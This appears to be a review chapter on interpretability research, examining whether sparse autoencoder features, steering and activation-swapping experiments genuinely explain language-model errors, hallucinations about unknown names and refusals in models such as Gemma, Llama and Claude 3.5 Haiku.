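Removing the feature for cryptographic keys lowered the model's accuracy on the keys sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct sentences to two. Accuracy on the other 255 sentences stayed at 92.5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had first suspected that the feature was disrupting the choice of name, in which case removing it should have raised accuracy on the keys sentences towards 92.5%.

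They list three possible explanations for this result and don't choose between them. The model may already have gone wrong before layer 8, in which case the feature is a by-product of reading "keys". The cause may be spread over several features, so removing one is not enough. Or the intervention may need to be made at an earlier layer. The second possibility is a familiar weakness of such tests. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, found in a preliminary check that removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it.

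Two further experiments would narrow this down. The first would remove the top ten features together, since they probably carry the same information. The second would take the object's whole layer-8 vector from a matched sentence, such as one about the ball, and copy it to the object's position in the keys sentence. If that restores the right name, later layers still read the object from that position, and an intervention at layer 8 can still reach the cause. If it doesn't, whatever causes the error has probably already spread to other tokens.

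Accuracy is also too crude a measure to show whether a feature contributes to errors. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied the same task and model using features at layer 9 that each respond to one name. Removing one of these features lowered the right name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits when that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. But the average lead was 3.71 logits, and the model still got 98% of the sentences right with fifteen such features removed, so measuring only accuracy would have missed nearly all of the effect. The keys feature could contribute a similar amount to the failures, and the published result would look the same.

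The ablation therefore shows that the failures didn't depend on this one feature at this layer, but the feature may still have contributed to them.

Features chosen for prediction tend to have some effect, though often a small one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a model that judged statements true or false under a deceptive prompt. It ranked features by their importance to a probe and, separately, by their importance to the model's output. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

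Even the features with the clearest effect did not account for the model's errors. In a run on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features made the model more likely to answer "true", whether or not that was correct.

### Multiple-choice errors in Gemma 3

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a much larger search for features behind errors. They gave two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, questions from eight datasets that cover common sense, science, medicine, popular misconceptions and fact-checking. The features carried information about errors. Classifiers built on them separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715 at the last token before the answer, but only 0.569 at the tokens of the question.

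To avoid mistaking another "keys" feature for a cause, they screened out features that respond to artefacts, meaning incidental properties of the prompt. They gave each feature four scores for how much its activity depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt's format, the order of the options, and properties of the text such as topic and length. They then ranked the tested features on each score and rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on at least one.

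The screen is useful but has two limits. First, it is relative, so about a fifth of the features must fail even if none depends much on artefacts. If the four scores were unrelated to one another, $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, would fail. Second, it can reject real causes. For example, a feature that makes the model favour the letter B could be the reason it picks B when the answer is C. But the feature's activity may well vary with the position of the correct answer, in which case it fails the screen.

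Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed the screen and several other requirements, such as predicting errors in at least two datasets. Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept the best 300 and then chose 55 whose directions pointed strongly towards either the correct letter or the strongest wrong one. They edited one feature at a time on test questions where it was highly active. They tested each feature-prompt pair with five edits: setting the feature to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations.

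| Tokens edited | Features | Edits | Average size of the change in margin | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or options | Selected | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Question or options | Random active | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token | Random active | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

When the edits were to the question or the options, the selected features moved the margin 0.041 logits more than random ones did (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067). After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edit and similar factors, a clear difference remained only for the options. At the last token, the selected features had less effect than the random ones.

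They also report that the selected features corrected a larger share of wrong answers than random features did, 0.189% against 0.058%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same pair can count up to five times. The selected features' 35 corrections came from 14 pairs, and the random features' 8 corrections came from 8 pairs. Counted by pair, the rates are nearly the same, at about 0.17% and 0.14% of all pairs tested.

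The direction of the effects was no more dependable. The selected features damaged as many answers as they corrected, and the average change in margin was close to zero. Only about half of the pairs showed a steadily larger effect as the feature was raised further. When the prompt's format or the order of options changed, the selected features were not detectably more consistent than random ones in whether they helped or hurt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context and are not the mechanism of the errors.

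That conclusion seems right for these 55 features, but the rarity of corrections is not strong support for it. More than nine in ten of the models' errors were confident, with a probability of at least 70% on the wrong letter. The correct letter then has at most 30%, so its logit trails by at least

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

A typical edit moved the margin by less than a quarter of that. A feature could contribute to a confident wrong answer even if removing it left the answer wrong. The unstable directions are better evidence that a feature doesn't consistently cause errors, because one that did should consistently push towards the wrong answer.

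### A claim to have found the features that drive hallucination

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the much bolder claim that a small set of features drives hallucination, by which they mean plausible but incorrect output. They built a detector for Gemma 2 9B on that basis.

The detector has three stages. The first looks for the layers where false answers diverge from true ones. It defines the "energy" of a layer as the squared distance between the current feature activity and its average over factual samples:

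$$E = \lVert \text{SAE}(r) - \mu_{\text{truth}} \rVert^2$$

The gap in energy between false and factual samples was near zero in the first 23 layers, then grew about 20-fold from layer 23 to layer 35. Chen and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The second stage estimates how much each feature in those layers directly boosts the wrong token over the correct one, and keeps the top 100 features. The third stage trains a linear probe on those features.

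The detector works well, with an AUC of 0.93 on new samples from the dataset used to train it and 0.80 on a different dataset, ahead of eight other methods. With random features from the same layers, its AUCs were 0.76 and 0.68.

However, detecting hallucinations is different from finding what causes them, and none of the experiments in the main text changes a feature inside the model. The paper's "ablation studies" remove or replace only parts of the detector, such as the method for choosing layers.

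The energy measure doesn't identify a cause either. Suppose a feature averages 0 on factual samples and 3 on false ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. The average squared distance from the factual mean is 1 for the factual samples and $1 + 3^2 = 10$ for the false ones. The gap of 9 would be the same if the feature responded to a topic or phrasing that is more common in the false samples. As with the keys sentences, a difference between the two groups need not reveal what causes the errors.

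The second stage is closer to causal evidence because it uses the model's weights to calculate a direct effect on the logits. But it leaves out effects through later layers. It also ranks features by the size of the effect, which could let in features that favour the correct token. Chen and colleagues describe one selected feature whose ten strongest examples were all hallucinations in which the wrong answer was the year 1993. The feature might cause the model to write 1993, or it might activate because other parts of the model have already determined that answer. Setting the feature to zero and checking whether the answers change would help distinguish these possibilities.

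Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE's feature-selection method to their multiple-choice tests and made such edits. Of the 711 features the adapted detector used, 679 (95.5%) failed the artefact screen in every setting where the detector used them. This is far above the 59% expected in a single setting from four unrelated scores. The adapted detector's AUC was 0.775, barely better than the 0.761 from random features.

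Edits to the adapted method's features at the last token moved the margin by 1.76 logits on average, about seven times as much as edits to random features. Yet they corrected 0.33% of wrong answers, compared with 0.35% for random features. The adapted method's features therefore influence the logits, but editing them didn't reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. They were also active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the random features, so they are probably part of how the model chooses a letter in general.

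This doesn't refute the original result. The adaptation used smaller models from a later generation, smaller SAEs and two fixed layers, whereas Chen and colleagues searched all 42 layers and used 13. It also studied wrong answer letters instead of wrong facts, and the screen is meant to catch features that favour a particular letter. The 95.5% therefore describes the selection method in a multiple-choice setting. No published edit in the main experiments tests whether the 100 features in Gemma 2 9B cause hallucinations.

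### Thousands of tests and networks that have learned nothing

With 24,576 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 1,200 would appear to differ between failures and successes by chance. Moghadasi and Ghaderi guarded against this with the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with $0.05 / 24{,}576$, the next with $0.05 / 24{,}575$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of one or more false findings to at most 5%.

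A less strict approach limits the expected share of false findings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied it to 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, to find those related to the sentiment of a text. The method gives each feature a synthetic counterpart that resembles it statistically but has no connection of its own to sentiment, then selects the features that are clearly more strongly related to sentiment than their counterparts. With a limit of 10%, it selected 129 features, of which about 13 could be false. Enkhbayar treats the other 75% as unrelated to sentiment, though some may be related too weakly for the method to detect.

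Neither method would have caught the problem with the keys feature. Both correct for coincidence, but this feature's association with failure is real and would appear again in new sentences, because the feature and the failures are connected through a word. The significance tests also treat 300 sentences as 300 separate pieces of evidence. For this question, the evidence is only eight objects, one of which behaves differently, and any feature specific to that object will pass the tests.

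Another mistake is to compare a result with random guessing when a better baseline exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes similar results from neural networks. In a version of the language model BERT with random weights, some directions in the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

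A correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success needs a different remedy. The paper proposes running the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If $B$ is the number of copies and $k$ is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. In this test on BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. The layers that failed the test may still contain the information. A random network still passes on which words it received, and a review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, so a probe can beat guessing by using information that was already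 in the input.

The same holds for SAE features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and had a language model label the features. In many settings, especially for larger models, the labels predicted the features' activity about as well as they did for a trained model. However, features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. An untrained network can therefore also have the type of feature that responds to "keys", and a high score for the feature's label is not evidence that the model learned to use it.

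Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE but not the model. They started with random feature directions and required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point during training. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on how well labels fit the features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features identified concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They also did as well on a test of causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), so even a benchmark based on interventions may be only weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. However, the 0.8 limit allows more than a slight adjustment, because each direction can still have a component of up to 0.6 in a direction learned from the data.

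The right baseline depends on the claim. An untrained GPT-2 small would be a useless baseline for the keys audit because it would fail nearly every sentence. A better check is to shuffle the failures and successes among sentences that share the same object, so that "the keys" still has 42 failures but they are reassigned among its sentences. A feature that tracks the failure itself should predict the shuffled results less well than the original ones. The keys feature, which was active on all 45 sentences, would predict both about equally well.

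## Do features for known and unknown names explain invented answers?

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a language model that doesn't recognise the name can decline to answer or make up a sport. One proposed explanation of the made-up answers is that the model declines by default, but a feature for known names, active on a name like "Michael Jordan", switches this default off. On this account, the model invents an answer when the feature misfires on a name that the model recognises but knows little about.

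In GPT-2 small and Gemma 3, researchers started with errors and searched for features that predicted them. This explanation instead starts by proposing a mechanism, so researchers can test whether each part works as described.

### Finding the features in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2 complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, for example by naming a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. As they acknowledge, the labels are rough because a model can guess a fact about something it doesn't know.

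They then measured how often each SAE feature was active on the last token of a name. For unknown names, the score of feature $j$ on type $t$ (players, films, cities or songs) is

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of names on which the feature is active. The score for known names has the signs reversed. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. If one feature scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs, and another scores 0.5 on all four, the rule picks the second. This favours features that respond to familiarity in general over features that respond to, say, odd film titles.

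The two chosen features behave as their labels suggest. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The unknown-name feature was also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on labels taken from the model's own answers.

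For the causal tests, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat version of the model, which its developers had trained to decline some questions. They asked 100 questions about unknown names and added the unknown-name feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message, using a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The 2-billion-parameter model then declined almost every question. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

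In another test, they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model declined to answer far less often. This is better evidence that the direction matters in ordinary use, because the test adds nothing artificial to the activations. But the test removes the direction at every layer and token, along with anything else represented along it.

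The unknown-name feature may also interfere with recall. Some attention heads copy facts from a name to the end of the sentence, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known.

### The proposed circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) added the idea that declining to answer is a default. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "pickleball". When a user asked it the same thing in a conversation, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

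An attribution graph for the first word of the apology contained two competing groups of features. One group, for sports, promoted naming a sport. The other, which Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" features, promoted the apology and had the stronger effect. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user promoted this second group, which is why the researchers describe declining as the default. Features for unfamiliar names also promoted the "can't answer" features. When Haiku was asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku said basketball.

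Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in Haiku itself. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name apparently random sports, including chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

They also studied an error that arose without any editing. When they asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write, but it declined when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. Several of the known-answer and known-name features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than on the Jordan question. None of the known-answer features was active on the Batson question. Substantially weakening the known-answer features on the Karpathy question strengthened the "can't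 answer" features and eventually made Haiku decline. This fits the idea of a misfire well, since Haiku presumably recognised Karpathy's name without knowing his papers.

Two results suggest to Lindsey and colleagues that they had found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline, although the proposed circuit suggests that it might. The edits also had to be large compared with the features' activity on the original questions. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases come from these successes.

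An informal check on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the Batkin sentence in a base model. It added 4,697 features to that sentence, all active for Jordan but not for Batkin, at twice their normal strength. This raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. These features probably include some for basketball and for Jordan himself, so the result is only weak evidence about familiarity itself.

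### A replication in a larger model

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search in 2026 on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model from another developer, and the association held up. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). An ordinary linear probe reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941), but the difference is not statistically clear.

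In the causal test, steering the feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew. Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3% of the SAE's features, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of the same size. However, the model's answers about known names got worse. By Claude's grading, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. By the usual standard for controls, the ablation would still look like a success.

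On net, 8 of the 15 extra percentage points of wrong answers correspond to lost correct answers, so at most 7 can come from the model declining less. The explanation doesn't predict this loss, because removing a signal of unfamiliarity should leave correct answers alone and removing a signal of familiarity should make the model decline. Vicentino concludes that the edit induces hallucination and offers no way to make the model decline when it should. The label "known" also calls for some caution, since the model answered only 8% of these questions correctly before the edit.

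### Recognising a name and declining to answer

A model's activations could also distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones without affecting whether it answers. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that this happens in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. One SAE feature at layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model declined to answer. Adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model decline less often, the opposite of the expected effect.

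Galeone and colleagues explain this geometrically. They measured a cosine similarity of 0.12, an angle of about 83°, between a direction that detects invented names and a direction that produces refusals. With a detection direction computed from activations, the similarity was −0.06. The similarity between two unrelated directions in this model would typically differ from zero by about 0.02.

The exact value of 0.12 depends on the words Galeone and colleagues chose to define the two directions, which they built from the model's unembedding matrix. For refusal, they averaged the rows for words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted those for words such as "The" and "Yes". For detection, they contrasted cautious openings like "Unfortunately" with confident ones. "I" and "The" are each on the same side of both contrasts, while "It" counts as cautious for detection but compliant for refusal.

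A small cosine also doesn't show that the model's refusals are independent of the detection signal. Later layers can turn a vector in one direction into a vector in another, which is how one feature activates another. Galeone and colleagues warn against using the angle to predict whether steering will work. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle (a cosine of 0.20) and refused every question about an invented name.

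Their steering experiments are more relevant, but the results were mixed. Steering with the detection direction built from words reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. On 20 invented names, it raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80%. Twenty questions are too few to rank the two. Steering the layer-22 feature failed, but this doesn't contradict Ferrando and colleagues' result because they steered a different feature.

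In a newer model, a familiarity direction controlled refusals almost completely. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about well-known, obscure and invented athletes, with 42 names in each group. The direction was the average activation on well-known names minus the average on the others. Subtracting it raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered refusals on the other names from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies. The direction had a cosine of −0.14 with a separate refusal direction from a later layer, so a direction can strongly control a behaviour even when it is almost perpendicular to the direction associated with that behaviour.

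The edits were smaller than those in Gemma 2. Brzezinka scaled the added vector to the length of the residual stream vector $h$, which has 3,840 entries:

$$\text{added length} = |\alpha|\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}$$

A strength of −24 gave 100% refusals and a strength of 8 gave 0%. These strengths are about 39% and 13% of the length of $h$, compared with about 200% for Ferrando and colleagues. But Brzezinka edited every token, including those the model was generating, and tested the direction on the same names used to compute it. Brzezinka says the result shows strong control, and that further tests would be needed to show that the model's own refusals depend on the direction.

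The same study casts doubt on the idea that models generally decline by default. Models from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, also had activations that separated real from invented names, yet the largest model in each family produced no refusals in 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time when asked about real people, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. Whether a model declines seems to depend on its training and the kind of question, as well as on whether it knows the name.

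### The Gemma features at their natural values

Che and Li first repeated the original tests of the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had published, using the same chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 800 names not used to choose the features, the known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature did so with an AUC of 0.745. Steering with the unknown-name feature, at the lower end of the published strengths, raised the share of questions declined from 33% to 79%, as judged by a language model. The original scoring method, which searched for set phrases, would have given 92%, so the scoring may explain part of the near-total effect in the first study.

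They then asked 400 new questions about unknown names and set the unknown-name feature to chosen values at only the last token of each name.

| Value of the unknown-name feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

Only the extreme value had a clear effect. The change at the natural value was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

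Even the extreme value raised refusals by only 12 points here, compared with 46 under the published steering. Both experiments changed the name by about the same amount, but the published steering also changed every token after the name, up to the end of the prompt. Most of the published steering's effect therefore seems to depend on changing those later tokens, although Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature for its activity on the name.

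Che and Li tested the known-name feature by replacing rare names in questions with common names for the same things. For example, Gemma answers more accurately about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* when a question uses that name than when it uses the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-name feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). The full vector contained information that helps the model answer, but the feature didn't carry a measurable share of it.

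The interchange tests used 148 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about a known name and the other about an unknown name. Gemma declined to answer 58.1% of the questions about unknown names and 30.4% of those about known names. Che and Li used the fractions from their empirical contract to measure how much of this 27.7-point difference each feature accounted for.

They also tested a dense direction, the difference between the average activations on unknown and known names. Unlike an SAE feature, it can combine many weak signals. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used 400 pairs. The model declined 74.8% of the questions about unknown names in these pairs and 30.0% of those about known names.

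| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

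All four intervals for the single features include zero, but they are wide, and the highest reaches 0.39. Neither feature probably accounts for most of the difference at this token, but either could account for a fifth of it.

The small effects are probably not due to an insensitive test. Che and Li's positive control, the refusal direction, had a 29-point effect, although they edited it at the last token of the prompt rather than at a name. The dense direction is a closer comparison because they edited it at the name. Removing it there lowered refusals on unknown names from 58.1% to 41.2%.

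Installing the dense directions had the larger effect in Llama, while removing them had the larger effect in Gemma. In Llama, installing the value typical of an unknown name raised refusals on known names from 30.0% to 70.0%, close to the natural rate for unknown names, but removing it from unknown names lowered refusals only from 74.8% to 71.8%. This pattern would be expected if any of several signals were enough to make Llama decline. In Gemma, removal had a large effect, but installation raised refusals only from 30.4% to 37.8%, as if the direction worked only together with something else. Rescue was weak in both models, though self-repair may have lowered the removal and rescue figures.

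These tests support part of the original account. Every group that looked for information about familiarity found it, in models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and a broad familiarity signal at natural values affects refusals in both models that Che and Li tested. The tests give little support to the claim that a single SAE feature determines whether a model refuses. In Gemma 2 2B, the published features distinguish known from unknown names well, and large enough edits to them can control the model's behaviour, but their ordinary values account for little of it.

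### Whether misfires accompany invented answers

Nearly all of these tests measure how often a model declines to answer. The explanation also predicts which unfamiliar names should get invented answers, namely those the model wrongly treats as familiar. The Karpathy example fits this prediction, but it is a single case.

Brzezinka's data allow a small test of this prediction. Among the well-known athletes, Gemma-4-12B mostly declined to answer about those with the lowest familiarity scores, and the scores predicted its refusals with an AUC of 0.955. Among the obscure and invented athletes, where the model would have to make up an answer, the scores predicted refusals only weakly, with AUCs of about 0.6 and intervals that included chance. With 42 names per group, the test could miss a moderate relationship. Still, activations in later layers predicted the same refusals with AUCs of 0.96 to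 0.98, so the difference between inventing and declining was easy to detect in those layers and was mostly not a difference in familiarity score.

A model can also give a wrong answer despite an internal sign of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in a chat model from the first Gemma generation, leaving out refusals. One feature, which is active on text about undisclosed or unknown facts, separated the two with an AUC of 0.73. This is only an association, but if the feature does represent uncertainty, the model failed to act on it in some of these errors, which differs from a known-name feature activating wrongly.

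What the question asks about matters too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about made-up subjects in 15 relations, such as the constellation of a star or the chief executive of a company. For each relation, they used real examples to fit a simple map from the model's vector for the subject, $s$, to its vector for the answer:

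$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

The better this map worked on new real examples, the more often the models invented an answer about a made-up subject, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 across the 15 relations. Lu and colleagues suggest that when the map works well for a relation, the model can produce a plausible answer for any subject, known or not. In one example, a model placed the non-existent star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. They did not intervene on the models to test this mechanism, so it is a hypothesis. Still, every subject was made up, so a feature that only tracks whether a name is known would not explain why some relations produce more inventions than others. The correlation remained at about 0.7 after Lu and colleagues controlled for how real the names seemed, a possible confound because made-up stars might sound more real than made-up companies.

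In a related task, models made fewer errors when the wrong answer was the more famous name. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose which of two scientists fitted a description. In one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and 34.2% otherwise. If recognising a name simply made a model too likely to give it, models should make more errors when the wrong scientist is more famous. However, the models may know enough about famous scientists to rule them out, and choosing between two given names differs from making up an answer.

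A model can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to familiarity. In one case in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, a model would not give the square root of 27 when it had a prompt about being a preschool student, but it did without that prompt. An attribution graph suggested that playing a child had boosted "I don't know" features.

### What remains to be tested in Claude

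Nobody has published a test of the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit at natural values. Che and Li's audit covered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-70M. Its results don't transfer directly to Haiku because Che and Li edited SAE features one at a time, while Lindsey and colleagues edited groups of features from a cross-layer transcoder.

The Karpathy and Batson questions would suit such a test. A researcher could copy the known-answer features' values from the Karpathy question into the Batson question and see whether Haiku then invents a paper. Copying the values the other way would show whether Haiku declines to name a paper for Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues made edits in both directions, but they increased the strength until the answer changed. The features were only weakly active on the Karpathy question, so it is unclear whether that activity was enough to cause the error. A single pair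 would give only one answer in each direction, so estimating how much of the difference the features account for would take many similar pairs. Haiku's weights are not public, so only Anthropic can run the test.

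## Can a successful intervention still point to the wrong cause?

Swapping a feature's value between real inputs can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, even when the value stays within the feature's natural range.

Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$. In the bus-timetable case, $h_1$ is 1 when the question is about Saturday and −1 when it is about Sunday, but no later layer uses it. $h_2$ is 0 on every question, but if it rose, later layers would make the Saturday time, 22:15, a more likely answer. The model tracks the day elsewhere.

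A researcher tests the diagonal direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ by copying its value from a Saturday question, where the activation is $(1, 0)$, into a Sunday question, where it is $(-1, 0)$. The values along $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so the edit adds the difference, 1.41, along $v$:

$$(-1, 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) \approx (0, 1)$$

Now $h_2$ is 1, and the answer moves towards 22:15. The researcher concludes that this direction determines which day the model looks up. But $h_2$ never changes in an ordinary run. Copying $h_1$ alone, $h_2$ alone, or the whole activation does not change the answer, because $h_2$ is 0 in both questions.

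Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays constant.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Feedforward blocks contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 inner activations and projects them down to 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the inner space therefore have no effect on later computation.

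Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the sentences about John, Mary and the drink. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping the value changes the output as intended. They swapped values between sentences that named the two people in opposite orders, to make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the right name's lead in logits, so 100% means the two names have equal logits.

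| Swap | Inside the layer-8 feedforward block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feedforward block, one direction removes almost half of the lead, yet swapping the entire block slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without the disconnected part. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there the researchers removed the part that the three name-mover heads ignore when choosing where to attend.)

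They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned. They expect similar directions in any feedforward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the model's answer about a landmark from "Paris" to "Rome", and again the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that a popular method for editing a fact in a model's weights is nearly equivalent to an edit along one such direction in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why the method can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

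### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the "illusion" label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They began with a toy network from the original paper that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal seems to be carried by $h_3$. But swapping the component along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if $h_3$ had been swapped.

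Wu and colleagues then applied the test for illusions to $h_3$, the one direction that everyone considered genuine. After they removed its disconnected part, the swap raised the output only to 1.8, not 5, so $h_3$ failed the test.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using what remains of the $h_3$ direction, the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, at its reduced length. The swapping formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full output of 5. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the supposedly illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one combination of its hidden numbers. The test therefore either accepts both directions or rejects both, so the toy network can't show how well the test works in GPT-2.

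Their more general objection, which doesn't rely on this calculation, is that activations on ordinary inputs vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a feature may include some of that variation.

They also point out that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. In rotated coordinates, the same toy network computes $x - x + x$. The illusory direction carries one copy of $x$, another direction cancels it, and $h_3$ carries the third. On this view, the swap reveals a real signal that usually cancels out. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network allows this reading, but consider it unlikely for GPT-2 because nearly every block between two communicating components, including blocks with random weights, would have to contain a pair of strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

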